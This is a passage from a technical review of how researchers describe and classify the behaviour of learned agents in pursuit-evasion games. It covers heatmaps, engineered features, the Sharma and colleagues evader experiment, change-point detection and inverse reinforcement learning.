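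The choice of units also affects the components when a list mixes angles, speeds and distances. Switching an angle from radians to degrees, for example, multiplies its variance by about 3,300 and can make it dominate the first component. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the common practice is to divide each variable by its standard deviation first. Cell counts don't have this problem because they all share one unit.

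### Features that a researcher chooses

The main alternative to cell counts is a mixed list of engineered features, which are numbers that a researcher chooses to compute from a trajectory. These can include information about velocities and the other players that the heatmap leaves out.

Distance and bearing describe the evader's relation to a pursuer. If the evader is at the origin and moving right, a pursuer at (−0.3, 0.3) is 0.42 away at a bearing of 135 degrees, behind and to the left. Averaging bearings directly can give the wrong direction. A pursuer that spends half its time at 170 degrees and half at −170 is always behind the evader, but its average bearing is zero, which is straight ahead. Averaging the sine and cosine instead avoids this mistake. Average distance can hide close approaches. An evader that is always 0.5 from its nearest pursuer has the same average as one that alternates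 between 0.1 and 0.9, but only the second comes within touching distance. The minimum distance, or the share of steps below some threshold, is often more useful.

For a team, one can compute the area of the polygon its members form, as researchers studying learned pursuit were doing by 2019. Three pursuers form a triangle with area ½|(*x*₂ − *x*₁)(*y*₃ − *y*₁) − (*x*₃ − *x*₁)(*y*₂ − *y*₁)|. Pursuers at (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.4) enclose an area of 0.12. A large area means the team has spread out, but the evader may still be outside the triangle. Also, three pursuers in a straight line have an area of zero however far apart they are.

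Researchers who study robot swarms use longer lists of features. *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (2025) uses the average and variance of the members' speeds, the speed of the group's centre, how well the members' directions agree, and their angular momentum about the centre. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) reports that earlier researchers clustered swarms by five hand-made features and found six kinds of behaviour. One of these, milling, in which the group circles a common centre, was new for such simple robots. The paper itself replaces the hand-made features with ones learned from images and human judgements, because choosing good features by hand takes expertise.

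### Why a mean radius does not prove circling

Mean radius is an agent's average distance from the centre of its track. It does not by itself show that the agent is circling, because an evader that wandered evenly over the square from −1 to 1 without circling would still have a mean radius of about 0.77.

Cut the square into eight equal right-angled triangles that meet at the centre. In each of them, the edge of the square at angle θ is 1/cos θ away, and the average distance from the centre is

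(2/3) ∫ dθ / cos³θ, from 0 to π/4, = (√2 + ln(1 + √2)) / 3 ≈ 0.765.

This is within the range of 0.75 to 0.85 that Sharma and colleagues found for their evader against its trained pursuers. Wandering evenly over a smaller square, with edges at about ±0.65 to ±0.72, would reproduce the 0.5 to 0.55 they found against scripted pursuers. They also used heatmaps, but a reader who saw only the radii could not rule out wandering.

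The spread of the evader's distances from the centre is a better guide. Wandering evenly over the full square gives a standard deviation of about 0.285, while steady circling gives one close to zero. Shuttling back and forth along the ring also gives a value close to zero. To distinguish it from circling, a researcher can add up the signed changes in the evader's angle around the centre and divide by a full turn. The result is 20 for twenty anticlockwise laps and roughly zero for shuttling.

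*Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) combines measurements in this way when it defines milling. A score for deviation from a circle must stay near zero, and the robots' average speed must match their set speed. Without the speed condition, robots parked in a ring could count as milling.

The problem has also occurred with real robots. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) ran three programs on a group of human-sized wheeled robots and recorded their motion. They measured the group's size by its radius of gyration, the root-mean-square distance of the robots from their common centre. They also computed a radial index, the average of cos 2α, where α is the angle between a robot's direction of motion and the line outward from the centre. Motion directly in or out gives +1, motion around the centre gives −1, and an even mixture gives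 about zero. Milling order measures how consistently the robots circle in one direction, from 0 to 1.

| What the robots did | Radius of gyration | Radial index | Milling order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved out from the centre and back | 1.45 m | +0.57 | 0.175 |
| Circled, each chasing another | 1.4 m | −0.61 | 0.7 |
| Held their spacing in a slowly drifting lattice | 1.47 m | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The radius is almost the same in all three cases, but the radial index differs clearly. Imran and colleagues also checked the index against chance. They kept each recording's positions but shifted every robot's velocities in time and rotated them, and repeated this 200 times. In all eight recordings of circling, across three kinds of robot, the real index was below the range that covered 95 per cent of the scrambled copies. The same test would work for an evader, since scrambling its velocities would leave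 its heatmap unchanged.

A feature that works for one behaviour may fail for another. Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, applied four published feature sets to six simulated swarm behaviours. With one set of eight features and a standard similarity score, gathering together and spreading apart were rated more similar (0.86) than two versions of flocking (0.83). With a different similarity measure, the same eight features clearly distinguished flocking from spreading out. They also trained a classifier on each set. The best result, 49.4 per cent accuracy on test data, came from raw positions and velocities rather than from any of the hand-made summaries; guessing would give about 17 per cent. Each sample lasted only half a second and they tried only one type of classifier, so the features may not explain all of the low accuracy.

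### Rotation, reflection and a new arena

Features also differ in how rotating, mirroring or enlarging a game affects them. The last column of this table shows the effect of doubling every position's distance from the centre while keeping the time steps the same.

| Feature | Rotated game | Mirrored game | All positions doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts | Change | Change | Same only if the grid doubles too |
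| Mean radius | Same | Same | Doubles |
| Distance to a pursuer | Same | Same | Doubles |
| Bearing, measured from the evader's heading | Same | Sign flips | Same |
| Speed | Same | Same | Doubles |
| Turning direction | Same | Sign flips | Same |
| Area of the team's polygon | Same | Same | Four times as large |

Bearing and turning direction seem to transfer best between arenas, but no real agent's behaviour scales exactly with arena size, because the players' top speeds and the distance that counts as a touch stay the same. Dividing the mean radius by the width of the arena corrects the units but doesn't make the two games equivalent. A change of body can matter as much as a change of arena. When Imran and colleagues ran the circling program on flying robots, the robots still circled, but the radial index was only −0.19. A cut-off of −0.5 chosen on the wheeled robots would have missed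 the circling.

Taking absolute values removes the difference between a game and its mirror image. Milling order is an absolute value, so a clockwise group and an anticlockwise one score the same. The angular momentum in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* keeps its sign. Whether to keep the sign depends on whether left and right are equivalent for the agent. Even if the game is symmetric, the evader's network might not respond to mirrored situations in mirrored ways, because it receives the evader's position and starts training from random weights. A researcher can check by starting a second game from the mirror image of the first, velocities included. If the evader runs anticlockwise in both, its direction is a property of that network, and an unsigned feature would not record it.

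## An experiment that changed the pursuers and kept the evader

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, combined heatmaps and classifiers in one experiment. They trained an evader alongside three pursuers, froze its network, then had it play against five different teams. The evader's policy was the same in every game, so any systematic difference in its movements had to come from the pursuers. The researchers trained classifiers on those differences and concluded that the policy contains several strategies. The data are good evidence that the evader's play depends on who is chasing it, but much weaker evidence that it has several strategies.

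### The five teams

The three pursuers were identical in speed and size, and the evader was slightly faster. The researchers trained all four agents together with MADDPG for 100,000 games of 25 steps each, and trained only this one model. They then tested the evader against five teams, playing 1,000 games of 1,000 steps against each. One team consisted of the trained pursuers. The other four consisted of two kinds of scripted pursuer, the Chaser and the Interceptor, in every combination from three Chasers to three Interceptors.

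A Chaser heads for the evader's current position at full speed. An Interceptor uses the evader's current speed and heading to work out where it could cut the evader off. Neither script accounts for teammates.

Fernandez, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Heterogeneous Strategies from Homogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems*, had already used both scripts at the same laboratory, and they give the Interceptor's geometry. Let φ be the angle between the evader's heading and the line from the evader to the pursuer. Let θ be the angle by which the pursuer aims ahead of the evader. For both to reach the same point at the same time, the law of sines requires

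sin θ = (*V*ᴇ / *V*ᴘ) sin φ,

where *V*ᴇ and *V*ᴘ are the speeds of evader and pursuer. The evader's top speed is 1.3 times the pursuer's, so at full speed an interception is possible only when the evader is running within about 50 degrees of straight at the pursuer. In all other cases the Interceptor can't catch an evader that holds its course. It then aims for the point the evader will reach after travelling a distance

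*R* = *r* / √(1 − *V*ᴘ² / *V*ᴇ²),

where *r* is the current gap between them. With these speeds, *R* is about 1.57 times the gap. Fernandez and colleagues chose this distance so that the Interceptor's heading would not jump whenever an interception became possible or impossible.

### How often each team touched the evader

Fernandez and colleagues had tested the scripted teams against evaders from two independently trained models, also for 1,000 games of 1,000 steps. The table shows their averages beside the later results.

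| Team | Sharma and colleagues: touches in 1,000 games | Touches per game | Fernandez and colleagues, model 1: touches per game | Model 2: touches per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Chasers | 144 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.144 |
| 2 Chasers, 1 Interceptor | 907 | 0.907 | 0.876 | 0.998 |
| 1 Chaser, 2 Interceptors | 1,109 | 1.109 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| 3 Interceptors | 1,377 | 1.377 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| 3 trained pursuers | 99,700 | 99.7 | | |

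The trained pursuers touched the evader 72 times as often as three Interceptors did, and almost 700 times as often as three Chasers did. Among the scripted teams, replacing one Chaser with an Interceptor made touches about six times as frequent, but each further replacement increased them by less than 25%.

Geometry may explain why Chasers did so badly. Suppose the evader runs around a circle of radius 0.5 at its top speed of 1.3, and a Chaser follows at 1.0, always heading straight at it. Ignoring inertia, the Chaser settles on a smaller circle with the same centre. It takes as long as the evader to complete a lap, so its circle has a radius of 0.5 × 1.0/1.3, or about 0.385. Its heading is tangent to this smaller circle and points at the evader, so the gap between them is √(0.5² − 0.385²), or about 0.32, while a touch in the standard game requires 0.125. Two more Chasers would settle on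 the same circle and stay just as far from the evader. An Interceptor aims ahead of the evader and so leaves that circle, which would explain why a single one made such a difference.

Fernandez and colleagues tested two evaders, and the four scripted teams ranked in the same order for both, so the ranking is not peculiar to one training run. But they counted only touches and did not map where the evaders went. The circling that Sharma and colleagues describe has no comparable replication.

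It is less clear why the trained team did so much better than the scripted ones. Sharma and colleagues expect MADDPG to produce coordination between pursuers, but an earlier test at their laboratory gives some reason to doubt this. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), Barton, Waytowich and colleagues made one of three pursuers swing like a double pendulum and ignore the evader. They then used convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology, to measure how much its movements influenced the other two. Trained pursuers earned roughly ten times the reward of Chasers but influenced one another barely more than Chasers did. Pursuers that the researchers had linked with simulated springs influenced one another strongly, so the technique could detect coordination.

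However, Fernandez and colleagues found that when copies of one trained pursuer's network controlled all three pursuers, the team touched the evader less often than the original three did. The three original networks had apparently learned different ways of chasing that worked well together, even if no pursuer responded much to its partners. The trained pursuers had another advantage over any script because they had practised against this evader for 100,000 games and could have learned its habits.

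### Where the evader ran

The evader's mean radius stayed between 0.5 and 0.55 against all four scripted teams. Against the trained pursuers, it stayed between 0.75 and 0.85 and varied more. Sharma and colleagues describe the evader as circling in both cases. This description depends on the heatmaps, because the radii alone do not rule out wandering.

The radii don't show whether the pursuers simply pushed the evader onto a different track, but the touch counts help answer this. Three Chasers made 144 touches in 1,000 games, so the evader ran its tight loop without contact in at least 856 of them. Contact could still partly explain the wide loop.

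The mean radii of single games form two groups between 0.5 and 0.55. Sharma and colleagues describe these as two distinct circling behaviours, and report them against all four scripted teams. They suggest that the evader adjusts its radius to escape. The groups are at most 0.05 apart, a tenth of the radius, and there are at least two other explanations for such a small difference.

One possibility is that the loops were the same size but in different places. The paper's formula for the mean radius measures distance from the evader's average position in that game, but the caption of the figure with the histograms defines it as distance from the centre of the arena. For a loop of radius 0.5 centred 0.3 from the centre of the arena, the formula gives 0.5 and the caption's definition gives about 0.55. A single loop size could therefore produce both groups if the caption is right, but if the formula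 is right, the loops differed in size.

The other possibility is that the evader ran clockwise in some games and anticlockwise in others. Its network may respond differently to mirrored situations, so its loop could be slightly larger in one direction. The random starting positions would then determine which loop the evader settled into. A signed count of laps would show whether the two groups match the two directions.

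Both explanations are consistent with the two groups appearing against every scripted team. If they did, the make-up of the team did not decide which loop the evader ran, and it is hard to see the groups as responses to particular opponents.

### Recovering the team from the heatmap

Sharma and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the heatmaps of all 5,000 games. On the 5×5 grid, which gave the highest explained variance, a plot of the first three components clearly separated the games against trained pursuers from the rest. On the 20×20 and 100×100 grids, the clusters moved closer together, and the games against trained pursuers merged with those against one of the scripted teams. The researchers found it counter-intuitive that larger cells worked better, but noise in the nearly empty cells of the finer grids could explain it.

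The trained team is easy to separate on the coarse grid because only the wide loop reaches the outer cells. A single threshold on the share of time spent in those cells would probably be enough. The scripted teams are harder to tell apart, and Sharma and colleagues write that the differences between these teams' heatmaps are difficult to see by eye.

They therefore trained ten classifiers to name the pursuing team from the evader's positions. They tested each by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the games into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The last column of the table assumes that every classifier sorted all 5,000 games into five teams, which would explain why all ten accuracies are exact multiples of 1/5,000. The accuracies might instead be averages over pairs of teams, since the paper mentions one-against-one comparisons between teams.

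| Classifier | How it decides | Accuracy | Games given to the wrong team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | A small neural network | 98.66% | 67 |
| Random forest | Many decision trees vote | 98.54% | 73 |
| Random committee | Several randomised models vote | 98.04% | 98 |
| Logistic model tree | A tree with a logistic regression at each end point | 97.82% | 109 |
| Classification via regression | One regression model for each team | 97.78% | 111 |
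| Bagging | Models trained on resampled games vote | 97.32% | 134 |
| Simple logistic | A logistic regression built up step by step | 97.12% | 144 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sums of the cell counts | 96.96% | 152 |
| Support vector machine | A curved boundary between teams | 96.36% | 182 |
| J48 | A single decision tree | 96.16% | 192 |

With five equally common teams, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. A classifier that always identified the trained team and guessed among the other four would be right 40 per cent of the time. The classifiers scored 96 per cent or more, so they must have distinguished the four scripted teams from one another as well. The evader's mean radius fell in the same narrow band against all four, so the heatmaps evidently contain information that the mean radius does not.

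Sharma and colleagues used ten classifiers to show that the result does not depend on the choice of algorithm, and the table supports this. But the classifiers are not ten independent confirmations, because they all learned from the same games, labels and evader.

The paper does not analyze which cells the classifiers relied on. The classifiers may have used the size of the loop, the position of its middle, or the opening steps before the evader settled into a loop. Two of them would make this easy to check. Logistic regression assigns a weight to each cell for each team, and J48 produces a tree of yes-or-no tests on the cell counts that a person can read. Both were nearly as accurate as the neural network, so inspecting them would be worthwhile.

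### Does the policy hold several strategies?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the learned policy "contains multiple strategies to deal with different adversaries". The U.S. Army (2022) described the work as a way to identify an agent's strategy, and suggested that sorting an evader's behaviour this way may help predict and catch enemy targets.

The labels do not support using the classifiers to identify an evader's strategy. They named the pursuing team, while the evader's policy stayed the same in all 5,000 games. The classifiers learned to identify the pursuers, but could not have learned to distinguish evader policies because they saw only one. To learn that, a classifier needs examples of evaders with different strategies. A heatmap of a football's positions would probably also reveal which of five teams had been attacking, even though a football has no strategy.

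The method does work for telling known teams apart. The four scripted teams follow known rules, and a classifier given only the evader's positions could identify the team with few errors. This might help someone who could see the target but not its pursuers, at least if the pursuers came from a short list of known teams. Sharma and colleagues partly had this use in mind, since they hope eventually to help agents recognise their teammates' strategies and adapt to them.

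The information available to the evader's network also limits the claim. In the original MADDPG experiments, Lowe and colleagues used feed-forward networks, which compute each action from the current observation alone. If the evader's network was also feed-forward, it could not gather evidence during a game about whether it faced Chasers or Interceptors. Its observation contains the pursuers' positions but not their velocities, so a Chaser and an Interceptor at the same spot produce identical inputs. The evader could then play differently against the two only because their rules lead to different positions during the game.

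Some agents do literally hold several strategies. Lowe and colleagues also trained agents with several sub-policies, each a separate network, one of which the program picks at random for each game. They did this to make agents less dependent on the habits of particular opponents. The evader of Sharma and colleagues has only one network, so a claim that it holds several strategies must rest on how that network responds to its inputs.

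A single rule could produce both of the measured radii. For example, an evader could circle the centre while trying to stay 0.32 from the nearest pursuer. Against Chasers, it would settle into a loop of radius 0.5, where the gap behind it stabilises at 0.32. Against a pursuer that circles at radius 0.48 and stays level with it, the evader would settle into a loop of radius 0.8. The real evader clearly didn't keep the trained pursuers 0.32 away, because they touched it so often, but some other single rule might fit its behaviour.

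Whether there are two strategies also depends on what counts as one. A feed-forward network is a single function, and one can always describe a function as one complicated rule or as several simple rules for different situations. It would be more useful to test whether a simple rule fitted to the evader's actions against the trained pursuers also predicts its actions against three Chasers. If it did, there would be no reason to speak of a second strategy. If it failed, and a different simple rule worked against the Chasers, Sharma and colleagues' claim would be much stronger.

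Another weakness is that all 5,000 games come from one training run. A different seed might have produced an evader that zigzags, or one that circles at the same radius whoever is chasing it. Sharma and colleagues call for more data to confirm their findings.

The test games were also forty times as long as the training games. In the standard code for the environment, each step advances the clock by 0.1, so an evader at top speed needs about 24 steps to run once around a circle of radius 0.5. A training game therefore lasted about one lap. Training never directly rewarded the evader for circling twenty or forty times, and any situation that arises only after many laps was new to it. The same is true of the test games against the trained pursuers, which the paper treats as showing how the evader learned to play.

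Barton and colleagues trained for 25 steps and tested for 2,000. They explain that 25 steps were enough for learning and that their analysis required long records. A heatmap also needs many steps, but Sharma and colleagues could have collected the same million steps per team from 40,000 games of 25 steps, each with new starting positions. If the tight and wide loops also appeared in those games, the length of the test could not be the cause.

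### Behaviour that the training partners did not bring out

Sharma and colleagues also make a more modest, better-supported claim that a trained policy may contain effective behaviours that appear only when conditions differ from those of training. The evader's mean radius never fell below 0.75 in 1,000 games against its training partners, but it stayed at or below 0.55 against the scripted teams, which almost never touched the evader. Someone who had watched only the games against its partners would wrongly have expected a wide loop against Chasers as well.

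This holds whether the evader follows one rule or two. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation, but any one group of opponents produces only some of those observations. Changing the opponents is an easy way to see more of the policy, and it requires no access to the network. This makes the experiment valuable even though its classifiers do not identify the evader's strategies.

It is less clear that the tight loop was new to the evader, because during training it also met many earlier versions of its partners. The first ones moved almost at random, and some later ones may have chased it much as Chasers do. MADDPG's memory holds a million steps, or 40,000 games of 25 steps, so an old game could keep shaping the evader's policy long after the pursuers had changed. The evader may have learned the tight loop because it worked against earlier pursuers, and then kept it. Researchers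 could check this by saving copies of the pursuers at intervals during training and playing the finished evader against each copy.

Some newer projects already save such copies. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, trained one drone to chase another, and in two of their three training methods each side practised against a pool of its opponent's earlier versions. They then tested saved pursuers against saved evaders. They also tested an evader trained by self-play against a scripted pursuer that always tracked it directly. The evader dashed behind the pursuer, slowed until the pursuer began to turn, and then it too ended up circling, staying outside the pursuer's field of view.

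Tang and colleagues explain this as exploiting the pursuer's slow turning. The reward is a more direct explanation, because it favoured an evader that stayed out of the pursuer's cone of vision, and circling behind the pursuer achieves that. The paper illustrates the manoeuvre with an example but doesn't count how often it occurred. Its scores against scripted opponents are also hard to interpret, because they are meant to give the share of time that the evader was in view, yet the text treats a rise from 0.28 to 0.81 as an improvement in the evader's survival.

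*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has the clearest recent figures on play against unfamiliar opponents. In it, Gavin and Bronz paired every team of pursuers with every evader. Their strongest evader resembles the one Sharma and colleagues trained. Learned pursuers of its own kind caught it in most games. But three scripted drones that steered towards its current position and avoided the walls and one another caught it in 0.5 per cent of games, and it lasted the full ten seconds in 96.6 per cent.

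Pursuers can also fail against evaders they did not train against. Gavin and Bronz trained one team against a single scripted evader. The team caught that evader in 65.2 per cent of games, but caught the strongest learned evader in only 3.5 per cent. The learned evader was still free after ten seconds in just 11.9 per cent of games, and most of the others ended because a pursuer crashed. The low capture rate alone would have suggested skilful escapes, and a heatmap of the evader's positions would not have shown the crashes.

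### Predicting play outside training conditions

Sharma and colleagues found that the evader behaved differently against new opponents, but their method could not have predicted the change. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies that problem in a much simpler setting. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then gave some of them a second stage of training with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 games with each of 276 pairs of objects.

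The agents' choices between these objects were fairly consistent, even though training had not taught them how to choose between most of them. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, then used the scores to predict the rest. For 89.73 per cent of the pairs left out, across 108 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object did not have. The evader's tight loop could be a similar leftover from earlier pursuers, though mazes are at best indirect evidence about a chase.

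Those predictions still required watching each agent outside its training conditions. Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers instead of the 4.8 million in its network, and simulates how each stage of training would change those ten numbers. The simulation uses 57 fitted constants, shared by all the agents. When Brown and Young fitted these only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages, and did so better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the method may not yet capture the effect of order well.

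Brown and Young used one kind of maze, one network design and one seed per training history, and their agents had no opponents. In a chase, each side's movements change the situations the other faces, so a small error in predicting one turn can grow over the following steps. A fair first test would be to predict the evader's heatmap against the mixed teams from its games against three Chasers and against three Interceptors. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that averaging the heatmaps from those games would not be enough. The evader's circling looked much the same against three of the scripted teams but differed against the team of two Chasers and one Interceptor, even though that team's mix is between those of two of the others.

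## Testing classifiers on play whose strategy is known

A classifier trained on pursuit games might identify which opponents were present, which policy was playing, or which strategy that policy was using. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. For example, a classifier can tell two evaders apart by a small habit, such as a preference for left turns, even if both follow the same strategy. Sharma and colleagues tested only whether their classifiers could identify the opponents, and the classifiers were right in 96.16 to 98.66 per cent of games. To find out whether a classifier can recognise strategies, researchers need games in which they already know the strategy, usually because they programmed it.

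### Finding where the policy changed

Zaroukian (2019), in *Algorithmically identifying strategies in multi-agent game-theoretic environments*, made games with known strategies by switching policies partway through. In each of four 500-step test games, the team alternated between a trained policy and a fixed one. She reduced each step to one number, the area of the polygon with the agents at its corners. She then tried to find the switches from that series alone and to work out which segments shared a policy.

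For the first task, Zaroukian used change-point detection. *A more efficient algorithm to compute the Rand Index for change-point problems* (2021) defines a change point as a moment when the probability distribution of the data changes. A typical method compares many ways of cutting the series into segments and chooses the one with the lowest total of segment errors and penalties for cuts. Suppose the area over six steps is 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.41, and a segment's error is the sum of squared differences from its mean. Without a cut, the error is 0.135. One cut after the third step lowers it to 0.0004. If the penalty for each cut is 0.01, the method doesn't add a second cut, which could lower the error by at most 0.0004. Zaroukian combined several ways of measuring segment error, including ones that respond to changes in mean, variance and rank.

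She counted a switch as found if the algorithm made a cut within 20 steps of it. Precision is the share of cuts that match a real switch, and recall is the share of real switches that the algorithm found. The numbers of switches and cuts in the table follow from her precision, recall and the number of pieces in each game.

| Game | Real switches | Cuts made | Precision | Recall | Rand index | Largest error in steps |
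|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 235 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 25 |

Of the 18 cuts, 13 matched a switch, and the algorithm found 13 of the 16 switches. Some of these matches could be luck. The fourth game has seven switches, and the windows of about 40 steps around them cover up to 280 of its 500 steps, so a cut placed at random would count as correct up to about 56 per cent of the time. The Hausdorff distance in the last column is better evidence. It is the largest distance from any cut to its nearest switch, or from any switch to its nearest cut. With seven switches to match, random cuts would rarely give a distance as low as 25 steps.

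The Rand index is much less informative. It is the fraction of all pairs of time steps for which the real and detected segments agree on whether the two steps belong together. Most pairs of steps are far apart and fall in different segments under almost any division, so the score is usually high. If a game had ten segments of 50 steps and an algorithm put every cut 25 steps from the nearest switch, precision and recall would both be zero, but the Rand index would be 0.90. In Zaroukian's first game the index was 0.97, although one of the two cuts was 235 steps from the only switch.

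Even a correctly placed cut doesn't show that the pursuers changed strategy. If the evader breaks away and the pursuers string out behind it, the area of their triangle changes abruptly while their policy stays the same. A switch between two policies that form triangles of similar area would not appear in the series.

### Comparing the pieces

Zaroukian then compared the pieces by dynamic time warping, which measures how different two series are after stretching parts of them to line up as well as possible. Let *a* and *b* be the two series. The algorithm fills in a table whose entry for step *i* of *a* and step *j* of *b* is

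*D*(*i*, *j*) = |*a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ| + min{*D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1), *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)}.

The last entry is the total distance along the best alignment. The distance between the series 1, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 3, 3, 1 is zero, because each value in the shorter one can match one or two values in the longer one. This lets us compare pieces of different lengths, but it also hides differences in tempo, so a team that closes in over ten steps can match one that takes forty.

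Zaroukian reported a median similarity score of 0.96 for pairs of pieces from the same policy and 0.90 for pairs from different policies. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, gave a p-value below 0.001 for the 58 pairs. Her test statistic and effect size are consistent with 24 same-policy pairs and 34 different-policy pairs. With that split, a randomly chosen same-policy pair would score higher than a randomly chosen different-policy pair about 83 per cent of the time.

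The p-value is too low, because the 58 pairs come from only 22 pieces and are not independent. One piece can affect many pairs, as it did in the fourth game. All the cuts in that game were close to real switches, so its eight pieces should alternate between the two policies. Among the first seven, same-policy pairs scored 0.92 to 0.98 and different-policy pairs 0.76 to 0.89, with no overlap. The eighth piece scored 0.88 to 0.96 with each of the others, regardless of policy, and it appears in seven of the game's 28 pairs. A fairer test would repeatedly shuffle the policy labels among the pieces of each game, recompute the gap between the medians each time, and count how often it was as large as the real one.

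Zaroukian listed the high similarity between different strategies as a limitation. She also asked how useful it is to compare the results with policies if strategies can't be observed. This is a serious problem for the method. Switching networks changes the policy, but both policies might head straight for the evader most of the time. A single network might also change its strategy mid-segment, and the scoring would then count a correct cut as a mistake. Her results are evidence that area can distinguish these two policies, at least in some games, but they don't show whether the policies differ in strategy.

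### Known rules that look alike

Scripted agents avoid part of this difficulty because anyone can read the rules they follow. *Identification of Emergent Collaborative Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Howell, 2021) used teams of simple scripted controllers to check a set of features for describing team strategy, then applied the features to teams that mixed scripted and trained agents. The abstract reports that certain features were particularly useful for telling strategies apart but gives no figures. Howell acknowledged that the strategy of the mixed teams was not well defined. Researchers can't score a description of such a team because they have no known answer for its trained members.

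Strategies can be impossible to tell apart by movement, even when their rules are known exactly. *Behaviour Recognition with Kinodynamic Planning Over Continuous Domains* (Fitzpatrick, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2021) tested this with one simulated aircraft manoeuvring around another that flew straight. A planner flew the first aircraft by maximising one of five scoring functions, which represented flying straight, pointing at the other aircraft, pointing ahead of it, keeping it in front, and getting behind it. To identify the manoeuvre, a recogniser used the planner to predict how an aircraft with each scoring function would fly over ten steps of a tenth of a second, then ranked the manoeuvres by how closely the predicted paths matched the observed one.

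The correct manoeuvre ranked first or tied for first in all 720 scenarios, but the test was an easy one, since the same planner and scores had produced the observed flights, and there was no noise. The correct manoeuvre ranked first alone in only 434 scenarios, or 60 per cent. The recogniser singled it out in 136 of 180 scenarios when the aircraft approached each other head-on, but in only 66 when they began facing away from each other, because every manoeuvre except flying straight then begins with the same large turn.

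Pointing at the other aircraft and keeping it in front were especially hard to tell apart. The score for keeping it in front is meant to reward any position in which the other aircraft is within 90 degrees of the nose, but it rises as that angle falls to zero, so an aircraft that maximises it also points straight at its target. Because the two goals have the same best action, watching the aircraft for longer would not necessarily help.

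One response is to create situations in which the candidates differ. *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks* (2024) trained networks to identify which of four tactics an attacking swarm was using from the attackers' positions and velocities. The four tactics are the combinations of two yes-or-no attributes. In the follow-up, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (2025), unarmed defenders move to make the attackers reveal their tactic. A researcher studying an evader could use scripted pursuers in the same way. Both studies assume that the attackers never switch tactics and that the classifier has their complete trajectories. According to the 2024 paper, real tactics are likely to be more complex and to change over time.

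### Inferring a reward from play

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether rewards inferred from play identify strategies better than the play itself. In a combat simulator, the researchers ran 36 matches between a red and a blue force, each with three groups of three or four players controlled by the simulator's built-in AI. Red always assaulted, while the researchers steered blue towards an assault in 12 matches, a flanking move in 13 and a retreat in 11.

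The program recorded positions and health every three seconds. The researchers described a player's situation by six features, made up of the smallest and largest distances to living opponents, the same two distances for teammates, and two measures of the angles of fire. Their algorithm then worked roughly as follows:

1. Summarise the observed play by the kinds of situations in which the player spent its time.
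2. Choose a random reward, find a policy that does well under it, and summarise that policy's play in the same way.
3. Make a new reward that favours situations common in the observed play but too rare in the policies found so far.
4. Find a good policy for the new reward, and repeat until some mixture of the policies matches the observed play closely.
5. Keep the reward whose own policy came nearest.

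A classifier then predicted blue's strategy in each match after training on the other 35. It was right in 61 per cent of matches using the summaries of play and in 72 per cent using the inferred rewards. Always guessing the most common strategy would have been right in 36 per cent. The advantage of the rewards is small, at 26 correct matches against 22. With the rewards, the classifier did better on assaults and retreats, but not on flanking moves, which it often confused with assaults.

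When Rucker and colleagues grouped the rewards without using the labels, one of the three groups did not reflect strategy. It consisted of the seven matches in which the two forces had started very close together, and it included examples of all three strategies. Players often died quickly in those matches, before the game's AI had time to carry out its instructions. The labels recorded the strategy that the researchers had told blue to follow, but blue probably never followed it in some matches.

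In this experiment, the inferred reward came only slightly closer to explaining why the agents played as they did. The algorithm calculates the reward from the same summary of play, so the reward contains no new observations and may simply arrange the information in a way that suits the classifier. Nobody had trained the game's players to maximise a reward, so there was no true reward to compare it with. The simulation used for the inference was also unrealistic, because the other players repeated their recorded movements whatever the controlled player did.

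Unlike a heatmap, an inferred reward lets a researcher generate new play and check whether the real agent does the same. Rucker and colleagues took a first step by replacing one player with a policy learned from the reward. The new path followed the original for a while and diverged towards the end. They also suggested that a reward could predict an opponent's play after the environment changes. Such a prediction would be a much stronger test of an explanation, but a new environment is also where the ambiguity of inferred rewards matters most.

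*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for any true reward, another reward can fit the original environment equally well while taking any value wherever an action's results have changed. Suppose someone infers an evader's reward on an open field and then adds an obstacle. The earlier games do not constrain the inferred reward for moves that now end in a collision. Skalse and colleagues note that researchers commonly respond to such ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward fits. Restricting the reward to six features is one such assumption, and the inferred reward depends on it.

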